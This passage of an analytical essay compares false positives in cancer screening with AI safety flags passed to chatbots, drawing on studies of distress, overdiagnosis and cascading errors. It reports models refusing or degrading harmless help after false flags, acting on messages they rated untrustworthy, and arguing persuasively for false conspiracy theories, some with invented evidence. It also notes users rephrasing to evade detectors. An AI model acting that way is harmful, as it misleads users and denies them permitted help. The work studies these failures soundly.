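Before anyone knew the diagnosis, the healthy women were almost as anxious as the women with cancer. Most of the difference disappeared within six months, but some remained after three years, when women with false positives still scored worse on all 12 outcomes. Only four of those differences passed the study's strict test of significance, and the difference in anxiety was not one of them.

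The remaining difference in anxiety is small, equal to slightly less than one step on one of six questions, for example from "not at all" to "a bit". An average this small could mean that most women were slightly affected or that a few were badly affected.

One widely repeated result, from Brodersen and Siersma, needs more caution. They report that six months after a false positive, women's "existential values", such as their outlook on the future, had changed as much as those of women with cancer. The change was larger in women with cancer, by 1.15 points on a 12-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The scale also counts changes for the better, so a high score isn't necessarily a sign of harm.

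Solbjør, Forsmo and colleagues (2018), in *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway*, used the same questionnaire and found less lasting distress. After six months, women with false positives differed significantly from women with normal results on only two scales. But only 52 women with false positives still answered the questionnaire at that point, too few to rule out effects as large as those found in Denmark.

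The choice of questionnaire explains part of the disagreement in the wider research. Studies that measure general anxiety tend to find no lasting effect, while studies that measure fear of breast cancer often find one. *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990) reported both patterns in the same group of 126 women. Eighteen months after the false alarm, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with normal results, and 5% called it the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Yet their quality of life was the same as the other women's, and 98% would attend another screening. A false alarm about cancer seems to frighten most people for weeks and leave a minority with a lasting worry about the disease.

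### Injuries from the follow-up

In the English bowel screening programme, 0.65% of colonoscopies lead to bleeding, 0.04% to bleeding that requires a transfusion and 0.06% to a hole in the bowel, according to *Recent advances in colonoscopy*. About 32,000 people in the Danish study had a colonoscopy within six months of their test. At the English rates, about 210 of them would bleed and 19 would have a hole in the bowel, while the Danish programme found 2,086 cancers. The risk is higher when the doctor removes a growth, so the rates are probably lower for people with a clear bowel.

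The true rates may be somewhat higher. *The risk of bleeding and perforation from sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy* pooled studies of colonoscopies that followed a screening test. The more reliable studies found 675 to 780 cases of bleeding per 100,000 people, and the least reliable ones found 186 to 333.

Other follow-up tests are riskier. Lebrett, Crosbie and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting lung cancer screening to individuals at greatest risk*, cite a complication rate of 38.8% for a common type of lung biopsy, with major complications in 5.7%. At such rates, screening is worthwhile only if far fewer people have a biopsy after a false alarm, so lung programmes invite mainly heavy smokers.

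### Who comes back

A false alarm can also put people off later tests that they need. HealthDay's *Likelihood of Return for Screening Low After False-Positive Mammogram* (2024) reported on a study of 3.5 million American mammograms by Diana Miglioretti and colleagues. After a normal result, 77% of women returned for their next screening. Cancer Health reported that 75% returned after a false alarm that needed only extra images. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the figures for other false alarms: 67% after a recommended biopsy, 61% after a request to return early for a repeat mammogram, and 56% after two false positives in a row. Quickly resolved false alarms therefore put off very few women. Attendance fell further when women faced months of uncertainty before a repeat mammogram than when doctors recommended a biopsy.

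Some women who don't return to a screening programme after a false positive still have mammograms elsewhere. In a Dutch study, *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, about 78% of women returned to screening within three years of a false positive in their first round. Including women who had check-ups at a hospital instead raised the figure to 89%.

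Women who stop screening after a false positive have more reason than most to continue, because a flag that is wrong about a person's present condition can still indicate a higher risk later. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* followed 497,343 Swedish women and found that 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others.

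### Chains of further tests

Tests also turn up things nobody was looking for. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American physicians about such findings and the chains of calls, visits, tests and treatments that followed. Almost all had seen these chains, and 91% had seen at least one lead to something important and treatable, such as an early cancer. But at least once a month, 31% saw chains that led to nothing important, while 15% saw useful ones.

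The harm can be serious even though the first finding is often trivial. Of the physicians, 87% said that a chain of follow-up care had harmed a patient. Psychological harm was the most common kind, at 68%, followed by the burden of treatment and the expense, while 16% reported physical harm. Half had seen a patient end up in hospital. These are physicians' recollections, and dramatic cases are easier to remember than routine ones. In the most recent case, 59% of those who investigated further thought the finding looked important, but 44% were following local custom and 31% were worried about a lawsuit. A physician who ignores a finding may be blamed if it turns out to be serious, while the patient bears most of the harm of an unnecessary test.

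Being more selective about what to follow up can also mean missing serious conditions. *A Just Standard* describes a comparison on brain and body scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers from the UK Biobank, a large medical research project. When radiologists reviewed every scan, they reported findings in 179 people, of whom 21 had a serious condition. When the staff who ran the scanners picked out suspicious scans and a radiologist checked only those, 18 people received a finding, of whom five had a serious condition. The selective method cut false alarms from 158 to 13 but missed 16 of the 21 serious cases.

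### Overdiagnosis and the mammography dispute

A correct test result can also lead to harm. Overdiagnosis of a slow-growing cancer can lead to surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that the patient never needed. *Screening is not always healthy* (Yong, Wong and Voo, 2022) reports that among 1,000 men screened for prostate cancer from age 55 to 69, tests find about 100 cancers in 13 years and give about 240 men a false positive. Treatment causes sexual dysfunction in about 60% of the men with a detected cancer and incontinence in 20%, and some of these men would never have been troubled by the cancer.

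Nobody can tell which patients doctors have overdiagnosed, because treatment removes the evidence of what the cancer would have done. Researchers estimate the number by comparing a screened group with an unscreened one. Screening finds cancers earlier, so the screened group has more diagnoses at first. If all those cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the unscreened group catches up over the years. Any excess that remains is overdiagnosis. Short studies overestimate overdiagnosis because they end before the unscreened group has caught up. According to Lebrett and colleagues, the estimate for a large American trial of lung scans fell from as much as 18.5% to about 3% with longer follow-up. In an older trial of chest X-rays, however, the excess was still 51% after 16 years.

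The longest dispute is over mammography. In 2012, an independent UK panel chaired by Michael Marmot concluded that an invitation to screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by about 20%. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths and overdiagnose 129 women, or three for each death prevented. The 2013 Cochrane review by Peter Gøtzsche and Karsten Jørgensen was much less favourable. It estimated that if 2,000 women were invited over ten years, one would avoid dying of breast cancer, ten would be treated unnecessarily, and more than 200 would suffer serious distress from false alarms.

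The two reviews looked at largely the same trials. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen gave more weight to the trials that had assigned women to groups most reliably, which showed a smaller benefit, and assumed that screening reduced deaths by 15%. They also put overdiagnosis at 30%, while the panel's estimates ranged from 11% to 19%. The panel counted deaths over a longer period, which raises the number prevented because many of the women who benefit would have died years after the screening.

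Some estimates of the benefit are higher than either. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* (Sardanelli, Magni and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 analysis by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which found about 40% fewer deaths from breast cancer among women aged 50 to 69 who actually attended screening. That figure draws heavily on observational studies, in which the women who attend may be healthier to begin with.

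In both reviews, mammography saves some lives but overdiagnoses more women than it saves. A death is much worse than an unnecessary operation, so a woman could reasonably accept screening at three or even ten overdiagnoses per life saved, though another could reasonably refuse at either ratio. Screening invitations should therefore include the numbers.

### Why accuracy is not enough

In 1968, the World Health Organization published ten principles by Wilson and Jungner for deciding whether to screen for a disease. The disease should be an important problem with an early stage that a test can detect, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to diagnose and treat people, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be reasonable compared with other medical spending, and the search for cases should be ongoing. Only two of the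 principles concern the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the people who take it.

Modern programmes also require randomised trials that count deaths or other outcomes. Survival after diagnosis is a poor substitute, partly because of lead-time bias, in which earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival without delaying death. Suppose a man will die of lung cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. He survives for two years if symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 68, but for six if a scan finds the cancer at 64. Length bias also makes screening look more effective than it is, because slow-growing cancers stay detectable for longer and periodic tests are therefore more likely to find them than fast-growing ones.

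Lung screening shows why the trials are necessary. Chest X-rays do find cancers, but a trial of 154,901 people found that they did not reduce deaths from lung cancer. Doctors usually find lung cancer too late to cure it, and low-dose CT scans find it earlier than X-rays do. Lebrett and colleagues report that in a trial of 53,454 current and former smokers, the group offered CT had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer than the group offered X-rays, and 6.7% fewer deaths from any cause. A European trial then found 26% fewer lung cancer deaths in men and 33% fewer in women after ten years.

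Strong evidence of accuracy can also justify acting before a trial has been done, when the risk is high and a good treatment exists. Sardanelli and colleagues describe how several countries began MRI screening for women with a high inherited risk of breast cancer based only on accuracy studies. In those studies, MRI found 71% to 100% of the cancers, while mammography found 25% to 58%. Many researchers thought it wrong to deny MRI to a woman with a lifetime risk of 60% or more just to have a control group. A randomised trial that reported in 2019 supported the decision, since MRI had found more cancers and found them when they were smaller.

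Sweden's MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. In the final results, from 2026, the rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI group was no worse off.

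### From screening to AI pipelines

Denmark can accept a precision of 5.9% because people with a positive stool test get a colonoscopy, a much better test, before any treatment. An AI flag often triggers the intervention directly. At the same precision, a company that switched flagged users to a weaker model or closed their accounts would do so to 16 people by mistake for each correct case. The Areias pipeline is closer to the Danish design because it has a second model. Low precision at the first stage is therefore a strong objection mainly when a pipeline takes serious action without a good confirmatory test.

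Many AI actions are far milder than a colonoscopy, which can perforate the bowel. A help-line banner carries no such physical risk, and a refused question is rarely as frightening as a letter that suggests cancer. The Danish distress scores are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a refusal. They are more relevant to bans and police visits, which can also frighten people for weeks, but nobody has shown that the numbers apply there. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites evidence of a more useful general pattern, that distress after a false positive depends on how invasive the follow-up was.

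A patient with a false positive usually learns within weeks that the result was wrong. The harm can be much worse when the error goes uncorrected for longer. *Predictors for psychosocial consequences of screening for liver diseases* (Fichtner, Maun and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which uncorrected false positive HIV results led to depression, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI classifier may never get a correction, and the company may never learn of the mistake, because no follow-up test can establish what the user intended. If a chatbot refuses a question about viruses and the user leaves, the company's records look the same whether the user was a student or a terrorist.

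In AI systems, one flag can also lead to a chain of further checks. Slingshot AI's chatbot monitors a user more closely after a confirmed flag, and each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. If a company stores flags and uses them to lower the threshold for flagging the same user again, one false alarm could lead to several more.

Patients can also decline screening or follow-up, a choice most AI users lack. A Danish resident can ignore the test kit, and about one in ten people with a positive result had no colonoscopy within six months. A chatbot usually checks every message without giving the user a choice. This is easier to defend when the detector protects other people, since someone planning an attack would decline the check, than when it is meant to help the user, as most medical screening is.

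Some of the people AI detectors look for change their behaviour to avoid detection, which a tumour doesn't do. Someone who wants help with a weapon can rephrase a question until no flag appears, so a detector's sensitivity may fall after launch even if ordinary traffic stays the same. If ordinary users continue to set off flags while attackers learn to avoid them, precision would also fall. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some details of their detectors secret, but this secrecy makes it harder for honest users to understand a flag and show that it was wrong.

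## What the acting model is told, and why it may take the flag as fact

A doctor who performs a colonoscopy after a positive stool test can look at the bowel, and knows that most people with a positive result don't have cancer. An acting model can usually read the current conversation, but it can't check what the user intends, and it often has no information about how reliable the flag is. Its response therefore depends heavily on the information it receives with the flag.

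### Four kinds of hand-off

Suppose a novelist spends an hour discussing a last chapter with a chatbot, then opens a new conversation with "I've finally worked out how to end it." The detector flags the message for suicidal planning. The hand-off could take any of these forms:

| Hand-off | What the acting model receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Suicidal planning: yes" | How far the score was above the threshold, and what set off the detector |
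| Score | "Suicidal planning: 0.71" | What set off the detector, and what else the message could mean |
| Written note | "The user has worked out how to end their life" | The exact words, and any doubt about their meaning |
| Evidence | The message and the earlier conversation | The detector's own estimate, unless the score comes too |

When the classifier passes on only a yes or no, the acting model receives the same yes for every flag, however likely the flag is to be right. In the running example, 60% of the high-scoring flags were right, compared with fewer than 5% of the others. A score can separate these two groups if someone has calibrated it for real traffic.

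The note is the easiest to take as fact because its writer has decided what "it" means and left no sign that the meaning was uncertain. The evidence would have let the acting model notice the chapter, but it is the longest hand-off and the most intrusive, since it can include old conversations. The acting model may also misread the words just as the detector did.

All four leave out the most useful number, the share of such flags that are correct. The acting model can't work out the 12% from the conversation because it doesn't know the base rate or the detector's error rates. A developer could tell it in one sentence that about one in eight of these flags is correct.

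Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey how information about uncertainty changes as it moves between the parts of an AI system. They point out that a score can stay the same while people or programs take it to be about something else. For instance, a score of 0.71 for a message can be read as a statement about the person who wrote it. They also point out that a score may be good enough for one use but not for another. A score used to sort a reviewer's queue only has to put the worrying cases near the top, while an automatic action needs a reliable threshold. If one component discards the uncertainty, human oversight further along can't restore it.

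### Cascading errors

Researchers who built language software faced this problem long before chatbots. A typical system first labelled each word with a part of speech, such as noun or verb, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, then picked out the names of people. Each stage treated the previous stage's best guess as fact, so a wrong label at the start could cause errors in every later stage. *PASC* (2026) shows that if each of K stages is correct with probability 1 − α, and their errors are independent, all of them are correct with probability (1 − α)ᴷ. Three stages that are each correct 95% of the time are all correct only 86% of the time.

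*Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) proposed an early remedy that treats the whole pipeline as one network of uncertain quantities. Each stage passes on a sample of possible answers, in which likelier answers appear more often, rather than a single best guess. The system then picks the final output that is most probable overall. An interpretation that looked second best at the first stage can still be chosen if the later stages fit it better.

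Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, passed the first stage's probabilities to the next stage, which analyzed grammar. If the first stage gave a word a 70% chance of being a noun and a 30% chance of being a verb, the grammar stage weighted both possibilities accordingly. This raised the grammar stage's accuracy only from 88.51% to 88.70%, but the first stage was already right about 96% of the time, so there were few errors to repair. The method helped more when the earlier stages were less accurate.

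By that standard, a detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is a strong candidate for weighted hand-offs. For the novelist's message, the hand-off might assign 12% to suicidal planning, 50% to fiction and 38% to some other plan or problem. The acting model could then look for a reply that suits all three. This requires a detector that also recognises innocent explanations, but most detectors score only the harmful categories.

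### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are written notes of the kind in the table. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations. There is a good case for this, because a user might hint one day at wanting to hurt a former colleague and ask on another day how to find someone's address. The second conversation would look harmless without a note about the first.

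OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Mental health experts advised the company on when to write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI tested the system on simulated high-risk conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe-response performance across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved it by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

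These are probably real improvements, but their size is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%.

OpenAI also had the notes graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most notes had a small flaw, or that 83.5% were perfect and 16.5% got the lowest possible score of 1. These two possibilities would affect the people the notes describe very differently. The gap between the relevance and factuality scores is also a little worrying, since a false note that is highly relevant to safety is the kind most likely to change how ChatGPT treats someone.

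In ordinary chats, OpenAI found responses "broadly comparable" with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This is good evidence that the system doesn't make ChatGPT worse for most people. But it is weak evidence about the effect of false summaries, because the average would hardly change if a few users had them and got much worse replies. A more informative test would give ChatGPT false summaries about safe users and count how often it refused a harmless request or treated the user as dangerous. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, or how often a summary describes a danger that never existed.

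### How far a flag should move the estimate

In the running example, the flag multiplied the odds of suicidal planning by 90, bringing them to 1:7.4, a probability of 12%. When an acting model learns something new, it should likewise multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

Suppose the chatbot asks the user a question, and the answer is ten times as likely to come from someone with such plans as from someone flagged by mistake. The odds that the user has such plans become 10 to 7.4, a probability of about 57%. An answer ten times as likely to come from someone flagged by mistake would instead lower the probability to about 1.3%.

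Once a user has been flagged, the acting model must compare them with people flagged by mistake rather than with ordinary users. Many people flagged by mistake write crime fiction, grieve for someone or joke about death, so dark language is common among them. A gloomy remark that would be strong evidence about a random user may therefore be almost no evidence about a flagged one.

Suppose the acting model only rereads the message that triggered the detector, without asking any questions. If the message seems alarming for the same reasons, the estimate should stay near 12%, because the flag already reflects those words. Giving this second reading the same weight as the flag would count the same evidence twice, multiplying the odds by 90 again and raising the estimate to 92%. A more careful reading can still add evidence the detector missed, such as the word "chapter" two messages earlier.

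Double counting is harder to spot when the same evidence arrives by several routes. A detector might flag a message, a second model might write a note about it, and the detector might then read the note along with the next conversation and raise another flag. The acting model would see two flags and a note, all based on the same message.

### What models do with wrong information

An acting model that reasoned like this would give a bare flag limited weight. Experiments on other kinds of wrong information suggest that many models would give it too much weight, especially when nothing about the flag looks wrong.

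In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models tasks that required software tools and made some of the tools fail. The models treated an error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. Some of that 58.8% was general suspicion, since the models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. A false flag is like the plausible wrong value because it arrives in the same format as a true one.

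Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what 14 models received from three tools. The models repeated plausible false content in their final answers 68.0% of the time when it came from a web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summary of a document, and 35.5% when it came from a program that did arithmetic. Even on questions the models could answer correctly on their own, a false search result replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. Larger models did better, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still lost 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

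The summaries are most like a safety note, because the model that used them never saw the original document. In a harder version with questions about long texts, models adopted the false claim 94.7% of the time. Sometimes a model's written reasoning included doubts about a tool's result, and even the correct answer, but the model still passed on the wrong answer without a warning. Telling models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools, and labeling a search result as unreliable also helped.

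Telling the acting model how reliable a flag is may not be enough, though. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a sentence about what somebody else had chosen. When the sentence attributed a wrong answer to "a subject expert", the models abandoned 41.1% of their correct answers. When it attributed the same wrong answer to most people, they abandoned 12.5%. In another version, the source was one that was "correct N% of the time":

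| Share of correct answers abandoned | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Following a source that is right 90% of the time can be reasonable, so the figures in the last column don't necessarily count mistakes. The problem is that Qwen3-32B followed a source that was usually wrong as often as one that was usually right. A calibrated score would not help a model that does this. The test didn't let the models reason before they answered, which may have made them more suggestible.

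Even a model that distrusts a message may act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedule changes, asked them to rate each notice's credibility, and then had a user request the action in the notice. Each model carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful actions based on notices it had just rated untrustworthy. Harmful actions were on average 15 percentage points more common without the rating step, so asking a model to assess a flag before it acts may help somewhat.

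The wording of the request had a larger effect. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. This matters for pipelines like the one Areias and colleagues built, in which the hand-off specifies what the chatbot's reply should contain. A directive probably makes the acting model less likely to catch a mistake than a report of what the detector found would. It also makes the model more likely to act when the flag is right. In the experiment, the less directive wording reduced legitimate actions by about as much as harmful ones.

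General warnings had the same drawback. A caution about misinformation cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its legitimate actions from 89% to 48%. A developer who tells an acting model to be sceptical of flags should therefore expect it to ignore some true ones.

### False warnings during reasoning

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) measured the benefit of correct warnings and the harm of false ones in the same models. Four small open models solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Theron cut the solution off there, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The 10% acted as a warning that didn't identify the error. Theron then did the same after correct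 steps, where the warning was a false alarm.

In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction for the model to recheck its work whenever its confidence was below 50%. For those runs, the table shows how many percentage points the warning added to or subtracted from the share of correct final answers, and the resulting break-even precision. The last column gives the break-even precision without the instruction to recheck.

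| Model | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% | 67.3% |

Across all the runs, false warnings lowered scores by between 3.5 and 22.8 points. Correct warnings helped Qwen and Llama about equally, but Llama began to reconsider after 92% of false warnings, compared with 42% for Qwen, and lost about four times as many correct answers. Mistral reconsidered least often, but it could seldom fix a real error, so it gained little from correct warnings to offset its losses from false ones. Phi-4 reconsidered after 84% of false warnings and usually reached the right answer anyway. Its 20.5% figure is uncertain because the loss used to calculate it was small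 enough to be due to chance.

The same detector could therefore be useful with one acting model and harmful with another. If 60% of its warnings were right, it would help Llama slightly and hurt Mistral. If 12% were right, as in the running example, it would hurt all four models, and Llama would lose about 18 points on the flagged steps.

The models had little basis of their own for judging whether a warning was correct. Their stated confidence still averaged at least 95% at the step where they first went wrong. Larger models that reason at length may recheck their work much better. But a false flag about a user in danger is in one respect harder to recover from than a false flag about a maths problem, because a model can recompute the answer to the problem but can't establish by calculation whether the user is in danger.

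### How a label colours what follows

New evidence helps only if the acting model interprets it fairly, and a flag may change how the model interprets everything the user writes next. If a flagged user signs off with "thanks for everything, goodbye", the model may read that as a farewell note. Suppose the model starts with a 12% estimate that a user is planning suicide, and the user then makes five harmless remarks. If the flag leads the model to treat each remark as twice as likely to come from someone planning suicide as from someone who isn't, its estimate would rise to 81%, even though the remarks gave no evidence of risk.

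The best-known evidence for this effect in people comes from the psychologist David Rosenhan. In "On Being Sane in Insane Places", published in *Science* in 1973, he reported that eight healthy volunteers, including himself, went to 12 American psychiatric hospitals and said they heard voices. The hospitals admitted them every time, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The volunteers then behaved normally but stayed for 19 days on average, and by Rosenhan's account no staff member realised they were healthy. When one of them took notes, the nursing record described it as "writing behavior", as though it were a symptom.

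The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer objected that doctors had good reason to take the voices seriously. He also argued that the hospitals had noticed the normal behaviour, since they discharged the volunteers as "in remission", which was rare for patients with schizophrenia. The journalist Susannah Cahalan raised more serious doubts in *The Great Pretender* (2019). According to Rosenhan's hospital record, he had described worse symptoms than he later published, including suicidal thoughts. He had also left out a volunteer who had a good experience in hospital, and Cahalan couldn't trace most of the others. The study still clearly describes how a label might distort later judgements, but it is poor evidence that this happens.

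Yildirim (2026) ran a more controlled test on AI models in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*. The models did the same harmless tasks with no information about the user, with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, or with that description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2's average score fell from 62.3% with no user information to 55.7% with the description and 51.9% with the added sentence. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 59.5% to 50.7% to 44.6%, while GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

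More than half of each drop came from the description alone, and the effect of the added sentence wasn't consistently significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. The sentence came from the user, and a note from a safety system might carry more or less weight. Still, some of these models became less useful for harmless work after a single sentence about mental health. A false safety note could have the same effect for someone who never wrote such a sentence and doesn't know the note exists.

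## Corrections given to people who were not mistaken

A detector may judge from a user's message that a claim in it is false, or that the user believes a conspiracy theory or has a delusion. If the acting model takes that judgment as fact, it may try to argue the user out of the belief. The acting model can receive very little information about the judgment. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of whether chatbots amplify delusional language, tested a prompt that gave the model a "delusion score" for the user's latest post and told it to respond accordingly. The prompt included neither an explanation of the scale nor an error rate.

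### Three mistakes about a belief

A detector can wrongly flag a claim as a user's mistaken belief when the claim is true, when the user doesn't believe it, or when it is a matter of opinion that no evidence could settle.

Models are most likely to correct a true claim by mistake when the claim is new or private. A model has no information about events after its training unless it searches for them, and a search won't show whether a user's landlord has been opening their post.

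People also write about beliefs they don't hold, as when they invent characters, make jokes or ask for advice about a brother who thinks the neighbours are spying on him. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excludes fiction, jokes and discussion of other people's delusions from its definition of delusional thinking in a chatbot's messages, along with common beliefs that may be false, such as astrology. A detector without similar exclusions would trigger a correction of the person asking for advice, even though only the brother holds the belief.

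Opinions need different care from facts, because a model that corrects facts well may also push its own values. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests these two behaviours separately. In the values test, a simulated user has an unusual preference, such as one about palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the preference and helps. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst on this test. If a detector flags such a preference as an error, the model acting on it has no mistake to correct and can only pressure the user.

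### A fact-checker that mislabelled true news

The best evidence on wrong corrections concerns plainly true claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (*PNAS*, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans, a sample chosen to resemble the US population. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. In both groups, people saw the headlines either alone, with a ChatGPT fact-check, with a button that revealed one, or with a fact-check written by a person.

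The model was ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true, and three of them sorted its answers:

| | ChatGPT said true | Unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT's answers did not help people tell true news from false. DeVerna and colleagues measured this ability, which they call discernment, as the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points among people who always saw the answers, though this could be due to chance, and hardly changed among people who could click a button to see them. The answers did not improve sharing overall either.

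The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT because the researcher who wrote the human fact-checks always gave the correct verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes in a reanalysis that ChatGPT was correct only 52% of the time if "unsure" counts as wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a human author from the effect of correct verdicts.

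ChatGPT's fact-checks did some clear harm that the overall result does not show. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. Yet when ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, belief in it did not fall significantly. Even the human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines.

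In this experiment, correct "false" labels had no measurable benefit to offset the measurable harm from incorrect ones. This probably isn't true everywhere, since people may already have doubted most of these false headlines, and a warning can help more when a lie is convincing. If it were, the break-even precision would be close to 100%. Labels did some good when ChatGPT correctly called a headline true, making people 11 points more willing to share it.

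Of the 22 headlines ChatGPT labeled false, 18 were false, a precision of 82%, but half of all the headlines tested were false. If only 5% had been false, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%. Those rates come from 40 headlines, so the 19% is a rough estimate.

DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT was "now outdated". The researchers ran the ChatGPT part of the experiment in March 2023. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training, and a current model with web search would probably label most of them correctly. The finding that wrong labels reduced belief in true headlines is less likely to be outdated, because it depends on how people react to a fact-check. If anything, people may trust a better model more when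 it is wrong.

Later work has found larger benefits. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans invented social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%, and helped people distinguish true posts from false ones. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that these users may see AI as less biased. The experiment tested how people respond to labels, not how often an AI gets them right, and a source that Republicans trust more than professional fact-checkers can also mislead them more easily.

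Conversations with an AI can help people who wrongly doubt true information, as well as those who believe false information. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), one participant was 60% confident that a genuine report about an election in Kyrgyzstan was fake. After the AI supplied some background, the participant was completely confident that it was real. But the study found no lasting improvement in people's own ability to spot misinformation, so they would still depend on the AI being right the next time. In experiments with 80 crowdworkers, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues found that a language model's explanations helped people check claims except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

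### Models that can argue either side

People can ignore a label, but a chatbot can answer their objections one by one, which makes both correct and mistaken corrections more powerful. If a model becomes twice as persuasive whichever side it argues, B and H in the break-even formula both double. The break-even precision stays the same, but each flag does twice as much net good when the classifier's precision is above that point and twice as much net harm when it is below.

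In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) asked 3,996 Americans each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted, usually for five to ten minutes, with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the experiment that required accurate arguments.

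A model that argues for a false theory does much the same thing as one that argues against a true claim after a wrong flag, since both move people away from the truth. On that assumption, and counting each point of belief equally in both directions, the results imply these break-even precisions:

| Model | Change when arguing against the theory | Change when arguing for it | Break-even precision |
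|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 53% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | −11.0 | +4.6 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 39% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 53% |

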